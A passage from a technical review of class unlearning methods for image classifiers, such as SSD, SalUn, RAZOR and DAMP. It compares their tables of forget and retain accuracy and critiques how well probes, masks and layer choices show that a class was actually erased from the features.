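| ResNet-18 | Original | 76.27 | 80.90 | 93.40 |
| ResNet-18 | Retrained | 72.83 | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18 | SSD | 74.54 | 0.00 | 2.20 |
| ViT | Original | 88.88 | 94.70 | 94.40 |
| ViT | Retrained | 90.07 | 0.00 | 3.23 |
| ViT | SSD | 88.90 | 0.00 | 1.80 |

SSD also made a face-recognition network stop identifying one person while its accuracy on the others stayed at 98.4%. Foster and colleagues raised $\alpha$ to 50 for this network because faces resemble one another much more than the CIFAR classes do.

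The experiments on subclasses say more about sharing. CIFAR-20 groups the classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader ones, and Foster and colleagues removed one member of a group while keeping the rest. The table gives the share of the removed images that the network still assigned to the broader class:

| Removed subclass | Network | Original (%) | Retrained (%) | SSD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket | ResNet-18 | 79.3 | 10.7 | 2.2 |
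| Rocket | ViT | 94.5 | 22.3 | 5.1 |
| Sea | ResNet-18 | 96.3 | 91.5 | 75.4 |
| Sea | ViT | 99.2 | 95.1 | 97.1 |

A network retrained from scratch without pictures of the sea still puts at least 91% of them in the right group, because it has learned from other landscapes. In ResNet-18, accuracy after SSD was 16 points lower than the retrained network's, so SSD must have damaged features that the retrained network uses for related images. In the vision transformer, accuracy after SSD was close to the retrained network's, but so was the original network's. The membership inference score was 82% after SSD, compared with 66% for the retrained network and 88% for the original, which suggests SSD changed little.

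Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2024), in *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning*, replaced the Fisher values with the gradient of the norm of the model's output, so SSD no longer needs labels. Both versions of SSD compare the forget set with other data. A saliency mask ranks weights only by their gradient on the forget set, so it can easily select weights that matter to every class.

### Cutting a path through one layer

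Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot Class Unlearning via Layer-wise Relevance Analysis and Neuronal Path Perturbation*, return to whole units. They trace a class's score back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation. If unit $k$ has activation $a_k$ and is connected to unit $j$ in the next layer by weight $w_{kj}$, its relevance is

$$R_k = \sum_j \frac{a_k w_{kj}}{\sum_{k'} a_{k'} w_{k'j}}\, R_j.$$

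A unit that supplies 30% of the input to a score receives 30% of that score's relevance. Chang and colleagues compute relevance for a few dozen images of the class to be removed (33 in one experiment), none of which the network has trained on. They list the most relevant units for each image and rank the units by how often they appear in these lists. They then set the incoming weights of the top-ranked units to zero in a single fully connected layer, the one just before the output layer.

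Cutting more units gradually lowered forget accuracy. In a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, forget accuracy was 67% after cutting 10% of the layer's units, 11% after 20%, and 3% after 25%, while retain accuracy fell from 98% to 97%. On CIFAR-100, cutting 10% left forget accuracy at 1% and retain accuracy at 81%, one point below the original. In a VGG-16 on mini-ImageNet, cutting 10% reduced forget accuracy to zero with no loss of retain accuracy.

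The gradual decline suggests that the class is spread over many units in this layer. On MNIST, forget accuracy stayed at 99% after the top 4% were cut. Chang and colleagues conclude that networks with fewer classes store each one more redundantly and so need larger cuts. Competition between classes could also explain the difference. With a hundred classes, 99 others can overtake the forget class once its score drops, so a smaller drop may be enough.

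Adding random noise to the selected units instead of cutting them had almost the opposite effect. On CIFAR-10, forget accuracy stayed at 95% and retain accuracy fell to 79%. If these units supply evidence for the forget class, noise that activates them would make the classifier mistake other images for that class, which would explain both results. The units seem to be connected to the forget class, but disturbing them affects other classes too.

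Chang and colleagues avoid cutting the output layer because that would only suppress the class in the output. The same objection applies to their own edit, one layer earlier, because it leaves all the convolutional layers unchanged. A probe on the convolutional features would score exactly as it did before. They measure success by accuracy and by a membership inference attack on the network's output probabilities, neither of which would detect the class information left in those features.

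### Channels chosen by contrast with related classes

Contrastive Subnet Erasure edits channels throughout the backbone. In *Selective Amnesia using Contrastive Subnet Erasure for Class Level Unlearning*, Pramanik, Maliha and colleagues (2026) choose the channels by comparing the forget class with a few related classes. To remove airplanes from CIFAR-10, for example, they compare airplanes with a tenth of the bird and ship images.

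For every block, the method averages each channel over all positions and rescales it to mean 0 and variance 1 across both groups of images together. It then computes a covariance matrix for each group, $\Sigma_t$ for the forget class and $\Sigma_b$ for the related classes, and solves

$$\Sigma_t v = \rho\, \tilde\Sigma_b v,$$

where $\tilde\Sigma_b$ is $\Sigma_b$ plus a small multiple of the identity matrix for stability. A solution $v$ with a large $\rho$ is a direction along which airplanes vary far more than birds and ships do. The method takes the top $k$ solutions and gives channel $c$ the score

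$$s_c = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \rho_j\, v_j[c]^2.$$

So it searches for directions but edits channels. It selects the smallest set of channels that adds up to 85% of the total score, and pulls each one towards its mean $\mu_c$:

$$h'_c = (1-\beta_c)\,h_c + \beta_c\,\mu_c, \qquad \beta_c = \frac{s_c - 0.1}{s_c + 0.5},$$

with $\beta_c = 0$ for scores below 0.1. A channel with a score of 9.5 keeps only 6% of its variation. The last step builds these changes into the weights of the following layer, so the edited network is no slower than the original.

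In a ResNet-18, this selected 18% of the channels per block for airplanes, and the edited model had 2% forget accuracy and 93% retain accuracy. Forget accuracy was 8% when 12% of the channels were selected and 1% when 31% were selected. As written, the algorithm applies the formula for $\beta_c$ to every channel, not only to the selected ones, so the edit may change more channels than were selected.

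Pramanik and colleagues also selected 18% of the channels at random, and accuracy fell to 15% on airplanes and 84% on the other classes. They take this as evidence for their way of choosing channels. But randomly chosen channels should affect all ten classes about equally, and here airplanes lost roughly 80 points while the other classes lost about 10. Either airplanes are unusually easy to disrupt, or the control was not fully random, perhaps because it kept the attenuation strengths computed for airplanes.

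The choice of comparison classes gives clearer evidence of sharing. Forget accuracy was 2% in every version, but retain accuracy varied a lot:

| Comparison images | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Birds and ships, 15% of each | 94 |
| Birds and ships, 10% of each | 93 |
| Birds and ships, 5% of each | 85 |
| Trucks and cats | 81 |
| None | 76 |

Without comparing airplanes with other classes, the channels selected as most active for airplanes include many that are needed to recognize other classes. Trucks and cats have less in common with airplanes than birds and ships do, so a comparison with trucks and cats does not rule out the channels that airplanes share with birds and ships.

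For related classes, the evidence after the edit is mainly visual. Pramanik and colleagues made heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction. After they removed airplanes, the heatmaps for birds and warplanes stayed focused on the object. They count this as successful preservation, but a warplane is an airplane, so its heatmap could equally mean that part of the removed class survived. In a stricter test, they define a class on one dataset and measure forgetting on another, for example with CIFAR-10 airplanes and ImageNet airliners. They report stronger forgetting than other methods, but this test still measures only the network's predictions.

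CKA similarity between features before and after the edit was 0.96 for retain images and 0.31 for forget images, so the edit changed the forget class's representation much more. As with POUR-D, features that are far from the originals are not necessarily close to a retrained network's.

The class may still be readable, because $\beta_c$ is always below 1 and the method therefore never deletes a channel completely. A linear probe with weights $v_c$ on the original channels can recover the same scores from the attenuated ones by using $v_c/(1-\beta_c)$ and adjusting its bias. CKA changes when some channels shrink more than others, so at a single layer it could drop sharply while a probe lost no accuracy. Edits to several blocks may destroy some information, because nonlinearities lie between them, but measuring how much would require a probe.

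### Choosing layers and attention heads

RAZOR selects larger components, namely whole attention heads and MLP layers. It extends SLUG, a method from *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient* (Cai, Tan and Asif, 2025) that updates one critical layer using a gradient computed once. Ranjan and colleagues argue that a single layer is too little if the knowledge is spread over several. For each component $l$ with weights $\theta_l$, they compute the gradient of the forget loss, $g^f_l$, and of the retain loss, $g^r_l$, and score the component by

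$$\phi(l) = \frac{\lVert g^f_l\rVert_2}{\lVert\theta_l\rVert_2 + \varepsilon}\,\big(1 - \cos(g^f_l, g^r_l)\big)^{\alpha}.$$

The first factor is large if the forget loss is sensitive to the component, relative to the size of its weights. The second factor is zero, which rules the component out, if the gradients of the forget and retain losses point the same way. RAZOR forgets by increasing the forget loss, and in that case the same step would also increase the retain loss. RAZOR updates every component above a threshold and checks the result. If the network has not forgotten enough, it adds one component at a time for up to six rounds.

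The main experiments use CLIP. Forget accuracy here comes from a choice between one caption for the forget concept and one for a retain concept, so guessing would presumably give about 50%. On CIFAR-10 the results were:

| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Retain accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 97.0 | 83.0 |
| SLUG (one layer) | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| RAZOR, first selection only | 53.0 | 88.8 |
| RAZOR, full method | 52.5 | 89.0 |
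| RAZOR losses on all components | 51.0 | 78.0 |

Updating all components produced slightly more forgetting than updating a selection, but retain accuracy was 11 points lower. Adding components in later rounds made almost no difference. SLUG's weaker forgetting is consistent with the argument that updating one layer is not enough, but it could also be due to SLUG's loss, which differs from RAZOR's.

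According to the appendix to *RAZOR*, 12% of the edited layers in CLIP were among the first four, 56% were among layers 5 to 8, and 32% were among layers 9 to 12. An accompanying figure shows the text encoder, so these depths may not reveal much about where the image encoder represents a class. The forget loss leaves the same uncertainty, because it reduces the similarity between an image and its caption, which is possible by moving the caption's vector without changing any image features.

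To check the effect on related concepts, Ranjan and colleagues compared celebrities' similarity scores before and after removing Taylor Swift from CLIP. Swift's score fell to near zero, and the other celebrities' scores hardly changed. They also removed ten celebrities, one at a time, from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Its accuracy on the removed person fell from 97% to about 2% on average. Its scores on two general benchmarks stayed about the same, and its perception score on a third fell by about 9%. These results show that the model still works for other people, but the experiments did not test whether its image features still distinguish the removed ones.

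### Small sets that overlap

All these methods can stop a network from naming a class by editing a minority of its parts. Whether those parts belong to the class alone is another matter, and simple arithmetic suggests that they cannot. If every class needs a set of about the same size, one can multiply the share by the number of classes to get the average number of classes for each part:

| Study | Edited parts | Share edited for one class (%) | Classes | Classes per part, on average |
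|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues | Units in the last convolutional layer | 3.9 | 365 | 14 |
| Foster and colleagues | Weights in the whole network | 1.7 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Chang and colleagues | Units in one fully connected layer | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Chang and colleagues | Units in one fully connected layer | 25 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Channels in every block | 18 | 10 | 1.8 |

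Only Bau and colleagues deleted a set for every class, so their row is exact and the others are extrapolations. The figure for SSD is low partly because of its selection rule. A weight's importance for the whole of CIFAR-100 is its average importance over the hundred classes, so its importance can exceed ten times that average for at most nine classes.

Retain accuracy can stay high even when the sets overlap, because most pairs of classes have little in common. If the sets of 20 units in Bau and colleagues' network were random, two classes would share 0.8 of a unit on average, and deleting one class's set would barely affect the other. Related classes probably share many more units. Chang and colleagues and Foster and colleagues report retain accuracy only as an average over all the remaining classes, which can hide serious damage to a few classes closely related to the deleted one.

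The evidence for compact sets also comes almost entirely from outputs. Bau and colleagues, Foster and colleagues, and Chang and colleagues measured predictions or attacks on those predictions, and RAZOR's main measures depend on the match between images and captions. Only Pramanik and colleagues compared features, and they used CKA instead of a probe. Pramanik and colleagues' results with different comparison classes and Foster and colleagues' results on subclasses both suggest sharing between classes. This evidence is stronger because it shows what happens to other classes or what a retrained network does.

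Sharing also limits what deletion could achieve, even if the units were chosen perfectly. Cai, Kim and Joo (2026), in *Forgotten but Recognizable*, trained linear probes on the features of networks retrained without certain classes. The probes still recognised those classes, and recognised them better in more accurate networks. The retrained networks were not trained on images of those classes, so the features they learned for other classes must be enough to tell the missing ones apart. Deleting only class-specific units would leave those shared features in place, and deleting the shared features would damage the retain classes. One way around this is to train a network from the start to assign particular convolution kernels to particular classes, but that does not help with networks already trained in the ordinary way.

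## A controlled test of which weights to update

When a method updates weights selected for their importance to a class and the model stops predicting that class, the selection may have mattered little, because updating another set of weights of the same size might have worked equally well. SalUn is convenient for testing this because it keeps the choice of weights separate from the loss, so an experimenter can change one without changing the other.

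### The saliency mask

Fan and colleagues compute SalUn's mask once, before unlearning starts. They take the gradient of the classification loss on the forget set at the original weights $\theta_o$, and select every weight whose gradient is at least $\gamma$ in absolute value:

$$m_S = \mathbb{1}\Big(\big|\nabla_\theta\, \ell_f(\theta; D_f)\big|_{\theta=\theta_o} \ge \gamma\Big).$$

The mask is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. Fan and colleagues usually set $\gamma$ to the median, so the mask selects half the network, or about 5.6 million weights in a ResNet-18. Random relabelling then runs as usual, except that the mask multiplies every update:

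$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m_S \odot \nabla_\theta L(\theta)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the relabelling loss with its retain term, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Weights outside the mask keep their original values.

The mask seemed to help Fan and colleagues remove one CIFAR-10 class from a ResNet-18. The network still classified 10.7% of the forget set correctly after plain random relabelling, but only 0.1% after SalUn, and test accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points. However, they tuned the learning rate separately for each method, and for SalUn they also tuned the share of weights to select, so the comparison can't show that these particular weights mattered. They did try a random mask on an image generator, which then produced noisy pictures of the forget class and worse pictures of some other classes.

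### One loss, four sets of weights

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) ran the missing comparison for classifiers in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They removed each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and ten of the CIFAR-100 classes, one at a time, from a ResNet-18. Each removal started from the same trained network and ran for ten epochs with SalUn's published settings, and only the mask varied. One version used SalUn's saliency mask, one used a random mask of the same size, one updated the half of the weights with the highest Fisher importance (the measure behind Selective Synaptic Dampening), and one updated every weight. They repeated each run with three random seeds.

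The test used two main measures of the features. Prototype recovery averages the features of five forget-class images into a class mean, then counts how many other forget-class images a nearest-mean classifier recognises. Probe recall counts how many forget-class images a linear probe trained on all classes identifies.

An ordinary significance test would not do here. It can fail to find a difference between two masks merely because the data are noisy, and that is no evidence that the masks are equivalent. Habbati and colleagues used two one-sided tests instead, with a margin of 5 percentage points. If $\bar d$ is the mean difference between two masks over $n = 10$ classes and $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences, the tests use

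$$t_1 = \frac{\bar d + 5}{s/\sqrt{n}}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{\bar d - 5}{s/\sqrt{n}}.$$

A large positive $t_1$ is evidence that the true difference is above −5 points, and a large negative $t_2$ is evidence that it is below +5. Two masks count as equivalent only if both tests are significant. Each class contributes one difference, averaged over the seeds.

All four versions reduced forget accuracy to 0%. Prototype recovery was as follows:

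| Network | CIFAR-10 (%) | CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3 | 67.9 |
| Saliency mask (SalUn) | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Random mask | 93.9 | 26.7 |
| Fisher mask | 93.4 | 25.6 |
| All weights updated | 93.6 | 27.4 |
| Retrained without the class | 41.5 | 25.5 |
| Untrained | 25.5 | 22.4 |

On CIFAR-10 the masks are equivalent, and all of them leave the class about 52 points easier to recover than from the retrained reference. Based on the per-class figures, the saliency and random masks would still count as equivalent with a margin of 2 points. The forget class also remains a cluster after the updates. A silhouette score is close to 1 for a tight, separate cluster and around 0 for one that overlaps its neighbours. The forget class scored 0.66 in the original networks, between 0.61 and 0.68 after the four kinds of update, and −0.09 after retraining.

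Prototype recovery is much noisier on CIFAR-100. When Habbati and colleagues updated all the weights to remove pears, it was 3.8%, 5.1% and 48.2% with the three seeds. Most comparisons between masks were inconclusive, and they estimate that conclusive results would require about 40 classes. Linear probe recall varied less, differing between the four versions by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, and every comparison of probe recall passed the equivalence test.

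A 5-point margin is wide for the probe, though, because SalUn's recall was only 6.2 points above that of the retrained networks on CIFAR-10 (98.0% compared with 91.8%) and 5.1 points above on CIFAR-100 (92.5% compared with 87.4%). A mask could have closed most of this gap and still counted as equivalent to SalUn. The case for equivalence therefore depends on how small the measured differences are.

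The probe scores are also surprisingly high. The original networks classified about 81% of the test images from the ten CIFAR-100 classes correctly, yet a probe on networks that had never trained on a class identified 87% of that class's test images. The probe may have favoured the forget class. This affects all the masks alike but makes the scores hard to compare with those in other studies.

### Labels that were probably not random

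Habbati and colleagues' results suggest that the wrong labels follow the order of the class list, although they describe the labels as random. They recorded the label that each network gave most often to forget-class images after unlearning. On CIFAR-10, the networks labeled airplanes as automobiles, automobiles as birds, birds as cats, and so on down the alphabetical list to trucks, which they labeled as airplanes. On CIFAR-100, they labeled apples as aquarium fish, pears as pickup trucks and tanks as telephones, again the next class in the list each time.

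The pattern probably arose because the code gave every forget image the label of the next class. They attribute it to the geometry of the features, but a tank doesn't look like a telephone. The comparison between masks is still fair, because all four used the same labels. But the loss may have differed from SalUn's, which spreads the forget images over all the other classes. A single wrong label is presumably easier to learn, which might explain why plain relabelling reached 0% forget accuracy here but not in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

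### Does the gradient explain the result?

Habbati and colleagues attribute the equivalence to the gradient being concentrated in the late layers, so that any mask including a substantial share of those layers produces much the same update. Before any masking, the last two stages of the ResNet and the head accounted for about 92% of the forget gradient's squared length on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100. The features also changed more in the late layers. CKA with the original network stayed above 0.9 in the first three stages, and averaged about 0.62 in the fourth stage on CIFAR-10 after SalUn.

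The gradient on the retain set was just as concentrated in the same layers, with 95% there on CIFAR-10 and 79% on CIFAR-100. So the concentration is not evidence of where the forget class in particular is stored.

Much of this concentration in the later layers may reflect their size. Because the number of channels doubles from stage to stage, the last two stages and the head hold about 94% of a ResNet-18's weights, so a gradient spread evenly over all weights would have 94% of its energy there. On CIFAR-10, the fourth stage and the head hold 75% of the weights and have about 83% of the energy. The gradient of the relabelling loss, which drives the updates, has 99% of its energy in the last two stages and the head on CIFAR-10, but only 89% on CIFAR-100.

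On CIFAR-10, 71% of the weights selected by the saliency mask were in the fourth stage, slightly less than the 75% expected from a random mask. A simpler explanation for the equivalence is that any random half of this network includes about four million fourth-stage weights, which is plenty for redirecting one class.

### How much the masks overlap

If SalUn found the weights that belong to a class, its masks for different classes should select different weights. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap of two masks $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both divided by the number in at least one:

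$$J = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two independent random masks that each cover half the network share a quarter of all weights and together cover three quarters, so $J = 1/3$. Averaged over classes and seeds, the forget-class mask overlapped with other masks as follows. The percentages are calculated from $J$ and give the share of one mask's weights that the other also selected:

| Compared with | CIFAR-10 $J$ | Shared (%) | CIFAR-100 $J$ | Shared (%) |
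|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent random mask | 0.333 | 50 | 0.333 | 50 |
| Masks for other classes | 0.397 | 57 | 0.405 | 58 |
| Mask for the retain set | 0.395 | 57 | 0.400 | 57 |
| Same images, random labels | 0.674 | 81 | 0.727 | 84 |
| Fisher mask, same class | 0.832 | 91 | 0.937 | 97 |

From the overlap between classes they calculate a specificity index, which is the overlap above chance as a share of the most it could be:

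$$\frac{0.397 - 1/3}{1 - 1/3} \approx 0.096.$$

They read this as weak class specificity and conclude that SalUn selects largely the same weights for any class. But despite its name, the index is higher when the masks are less specific to a class. If SalUn selected the same weights for every class, $J$ and the index would both be 1. A value near 0 means that the masks for two classes differ almost as much as two random masks do.

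The remaining possibilities are that the masks are specific to their classes or that they largely reflect noise. Masks made from the same images with different labels overlap heavily, so the selection depends heavily on the images, but this doesn't show whether the class or the particular photographs matter. Comparing masks made from two halves of the same class's images would help. Noise is plausible because the gradient of the loss at the network's outputs is the predicted probabilities minus the true label, which is almost zero for an image the network already classifies correctly and with confidence. A few difficult images may therefore determine much of the mask.

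The table also shows that the Fisher mask selects nearly the same weights as SalUn, so it is hardly an independent test. The random mask is the informative comparison. Removing a class from the predictions doesn't require whatever the saliency mask picks up about that class, and using the saliency mask doesn't make the class any harder to recover from the features.

### Freezing the late layers

To test their explanation, Habbati and colleagues froze the fourth stage and the head and updated only the earlier layers, which hold about 25% of the weights. This should have failed if forgetting depends on updating the late layers, but forget accuracy still fell to between 0% and 4% in all 60 runs on the two datasets. Retain accuracy was about the same as in the retrained networks. The runs took slightly longer, typically two or three epochs on CIFAR-100 instead of one.

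| Network | Probe recall, CIFAR-10 (%) | Probe recall, CIFAR-100 (%) | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-10 (%) | Prototype recovery, CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn | 98.0 | 92.5 | 93.2 | 25.5 |
| Early layers only | 96.8 | 92.2 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| Early layers only, triple learning rate | 96.4 | 91.2 | 90.4 | 59.4 |
| Retrained | 91.8 | 87.4 | 41.5 | 25.5 |

The experiment shows that a network can stop predicting a class without any change to its late layers. As Habbati and colleagues acknowledge, the result also counts against their own explanation, because an update can produce forgetting without changing the layers where most of the gradient lies.

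With a frozen head, the network can give a forget image a new label only if the image's final features move. So the early updates must have pushed the forget class into a region that the head assigns to another class. This is the reverse of Gao and colleagues' head-only solutions. But the forget images moved as a group, and the probe could still separate them from the class whose label they now received.

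Updating only the early layers did not erase the class either. On both datasets, probe recall stayed about 5 points above that of the retrained networks. Tripling the learning rate hardly helped. It also lowered retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3 to 6 points, and in two runs forget accuracy stayed above the target. These results support the broader claim that this loss does not erase the class whichever weights it updates, although Habbati and colleagues left some choices untested, such as updating a single stage in the middle. The claim is plausible, because a loss that depends only on the outputs does little to make the network mix the forget images in with the others.

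Placement did affect prototype recovery on CIFAR-100. SalUn lowered it from 67.9% to 25.5%, the same as in the retrained network, while the early updates left it at 59.0%. Checking SalUn only with class means would therefore suggest that its features were as good as retrained ones, but the class was still easier to recover with the probe than in a retrained network. On CIFAR-10, neither placement lowered prototype recovery by more than about 2 points, so this effect of the late layers depends on the dataset.

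### Forgetting single examples

Other researchers have found that choosing where to unlearn does help, but most of their evidence concerns other tasks or other measures. One line of work studies memorised examples, which a network classifies correctly only because it trained on them. Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) found in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* that a network often stores such an example in only about five neurons or channels. They also developed a form of dropout that directs memorisation into neurons chosen in advance. Switching off those neurons after training reduced accuracy on the memorised examples from 100% to 3%.

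Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, turned this idea into an unlearning method called Deletion by Example Localization (DEL). DEL identifies the parameters that are critical for a given set of examples and fine-tunes only those parameters, using only the retain set. They report that their way of choosing parameters gave better unlearning and test accuracy than earlier ways, and also worked with other unlearning algorithms.

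This result is consistent with the experiment with masks. DEL removes individual examples, and its tests compare the network's outputs with those of a retrained network. The network may use a few channels only for a cat photographed from a strange angle, because the features that work for other cats don't work for it. The 5,000 training images of cats in CIFAR-10 have more in common, and features learned for dogs also help the network recognise them. A small set of weights could therefore account for one unusual cat even if no such set accounts for cats in general. The two findings would conflict only if DEL's choice of weights also beat a random choice at removing a whole class from the features.

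### Erasing more in some layers than in others

Gogineni and Nadimi (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, do remove whole classes. Their main method builds on amnesiac unlearning, which saves the change that each batch of training images makes to the weights and later subtracts the changes from batches with forget images. They subtract only part of each change:

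$$w' = w - \sum_{e}\sum_{b\in B_f} P \odot \Delta w_{e,b},$$

where $\Delta w_{e,b}$ is the change from batch $b$ in epoch $e$, $B_f$ is the set of batches with forget images, and $P$ is a mask of zeros and ones. In the first layers $P$ keeps about a tenth of each change, and in the last layers about half. The reasoning is that early layers hold general features that the other classes need.

Accuracy on the removed class was zero in every case. Retain accuracy in four of the twelve settings was:

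| Network | Dataset | Retrained (%) | Whole changes subtracted (%) | Partial changes subtracted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 73.6 | 13.6 | 73.7 |
| 4-layer ViT | CIFAR-10 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-50 | CT scans of organs | 92.8 | 18.0 | 89.9 |
| 24-layer ViT | CT scans of organs | 86.8 | 15.2 | 85.0 |

The partial version keeps far more accuracy on the retain classes, but it also subtracts much less in total. Shrinking the whole change by a constant factor might have protected those classes too, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from treating layers differently. The averages may also hide damage to individual classes. After class 3 (cats) was removed, the ResNet-18 classified only 44.7% of birds correctly, compared with 78.3% of horses. Gogineni and Nadimi do not give the accuracy before removal, so birds may already have been difficult for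 this network.

The method also depends on how the forget images are distributed over the batches. If a class makes up a tenth of the data, an ordinary shuffled batch of 128 images has about a one in 700,000 chance of containing none of its images. Almost every change would then count as affected, so subtracting all the affected changes could not single out one class. When Gogineni and Nadimi compared ways of choosing $P$, only 2% to 10% of the batches contained forget images. Anyone using the method may therefore have to plan for it before training.

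Within each layer, keeping a random subset of the weight changes preserved retain accuracy better than keeping the largest ones. This fits the finding that a random mask does as well as SalUn's. But as in the main comparison, the edits were not equally strong, because the largest changes add up to more than an equal number of random ones, so subtracting them alters the model more.

Gogineni and Nadimi recommend updating different layers for different losses. For relabelling, they recommend updating more weights in the early layers, because wrong labels could distort the class-specific features in the late ones. For gradient ascent, they recommend updating more weights in the late layers, to protect the general features in the early ones. The frozen-layer experiment suggests that, at least for relabelling, a network can stop predicting a class whether or not its late layers change, so either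 choice could work. The choice of layers may still matter a good deal for retain accuracy, and Habbati and colleagues accept that a mask can protect parts of a network from unnecessary changes. But Gogineni and Nadimi judge forgetting by the network's predictions, and every mask in the controlled experiment passed that test while leaving the class readable.

### One architecture and small images

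The controlled experiment covers only ResNet-18 and images 32 pixels wide. The three seeds vary the unlearning run but not the original network, so the results for each dataset come from ten trained networks, one per class. The retrained references trained for 40 epochs and the originals for 182. Longer training tends to tighten clusters, so training length may explain some of the difference in prototype recovery between the two, but it can't affect the comparison between masks.

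The most important gap is that the effect of masks on what a probe can read has been tested only on the ResNet, although Torkzadehmahani and colleagues and Gogineni and Nadimi both included vision transformers in their work. Every block in a standard vision transformer has the same number of weights, so a random mask would spread its updates evenly over the depth, whereas in ResNet-18 three quarters of the updates are in the fourth stage. If the masks were equivalent mainly because of that imbalance, a saliency mask and a random mask could behave differently in a transformer.

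## Editing weights along class directions at each depth

A saliency mask selects weights one by one. If a class corresponds to a direction across many units, an edit has to change many weights together. Several methods calculate such an edit from the features, and most need no training. They edit different layers, so comparing them may show how deep in the backbone an edit has to be.

### How DAMP finds and shrinks a direction

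Hatami and colleagues call their method DAMP, short for Depth-Aware Modulation by Projection. It divides the backbone into $L = 5$ stages. In ResNet-18 these are the stem and the four residual stages, and in a vision transformer they are five groups of blocks. For each stage, DAMP edits the weight matrix $W$ of the layer that takes the stage's output as input.

The edit starts from the class means of that input. For a 3 × 3 convolution, one input is a patch of nine positions across all channels, and the mean covers every position in every training image of the class. If the columns of $R$ are the retain means and $\mu_f$ is the forget mean, DAMP computes

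$$d = \mu_f - RR^{+}\mu_f, \qquad q = \frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert},$$

where $R^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $R$. The term $RR^{+}\mu_f$ is the closest that any weighted sum of the retain means can come to $\mu_f$, so $d$ is the part of the forget mean that the retain means cannot reproduce. DAMP then reduces the layer's response to $q$:

$$W' = W(I - \alpha\, q q^\top).$$

To remove several classes, it replaces $q$ with a matrix $Q$ whose columns are an orthonormal basis for their directions. The strength $\alpha$ depends on the stage number $\ell$ and on the accuracy $a$ of a linear probe that separates forget images from retain images at that stage:

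$$\alpha = \max(0,\, 2a-1)\cdot\frac{\ell}{L}.$$

Suppose the fourth stage produces three features, the retain means are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the forget mean is (0.6, 0.3, 0.5). A combination of the retain means can reproduce the (0.6, 0.3, 0) part of the forget mean, which leaves $d = (0, 0, 0.5)$ and $q = (0, 0, 1)$. If the probe is 90% accurate, $\alpha = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$. The third column of $W$ shrinks to 0.36 of its size, and the next layer responds to the forget mean as if it were (0.6, 0.3, 0.18). Its response to both retain means stays the same because $q$ is perpendicular to them. Individual retain images may have a nonzero third feature, and the response to those does change.

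DAMP calculates all five directions and strengths from the original network and applies the edits without further training. The fifth edit changes the head, the layer after the last stage. It can also be the strongest edit, because the depth factor $\ell/L$ reaches 1 only there. Inside the backbone, $\alpha$ is at most 0.8, so the formula shrinks a direction but never deletes it.

Residual connections may weaken the backbone edits further. The shortcut in a ResNet block carries the block's input past the edited convolution, so the forget direction continues at full strength unless the method also edits the shortcut. The residual stream in a transformer has the same effect.

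### Accuracy after the edit

DAMP reduced forget accuracy to 0% in every test on these three datasets. The table shows retain accuracy after Hatami and colleagues removed one class or several (two of the 10 classes in CIFAR-10, five of the 100 in CIFAR-100 and ten of the 200 in Tiny ImageNet). CNN-5 is a small network with five convolutional layers.

| Network | Dataset | One class: original (%) | One class: DAMP (%) | Several: original (%) | Several: DAMP (%) |
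|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-5 | CIFAR-10 | 89.60 | 90.33 | 89.66 | 90.34 |
| CNN-5 | CIFAR-100 | 67.53 | 67.35 | 67.57 | 67.42 |
| CNN-5 | Tiny ImageNet | 54.92 | 50.38 | 54.78 | 34.68 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 84.80 | 86.20 | 84.61 | 83.92 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 59.65 | 59.34 | 59.64 | 60.84 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny ImageNet | 53.44 | 52.80 | 53.34 | 52.12 |
| ViT | CIFAR-10 | 73.89 | 76.47 | 74.44 | 80.16 |
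| ViT | CIFAR-100 | 48.11 | 48.02 | 48.03 | 47.96 |
| ViT | Tiny ImageNet | 37.60 | 37.51 | 37.48 | 37.40 |

DAMP lowers accuracy only slightly, except with CNN-5 on Tiny ImageNet. But logit masking, which leaves every feature intact, did as well or slightly better in most of these tests, so the accuracies cannot show whether DAMP removed the class from the backbone.

The comparison with other methods is also doubtful for ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, SalUn kept only 63.96% retain accuracy, while random relabelling without a mask kept 86.32% with the same learning rate and number of epochs. SalUn's mask restricts which weights can change, which should not lower retain accuracy by 22 points. Gao and colleagues kept about 93% when they used relabelling to remove a class from a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, SalUn kept 30.12% in Hatami and colleagues' test, but 67.73% in *ESC*, where Lee, Park and colleagues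 used a pretrained ResNet-18. Selective Synaptic Dampening works quite differently from SalUn, yet its retain accuracy fell to within 2 points of SalUn's on all three datasets, so the two implementations may share a fault.

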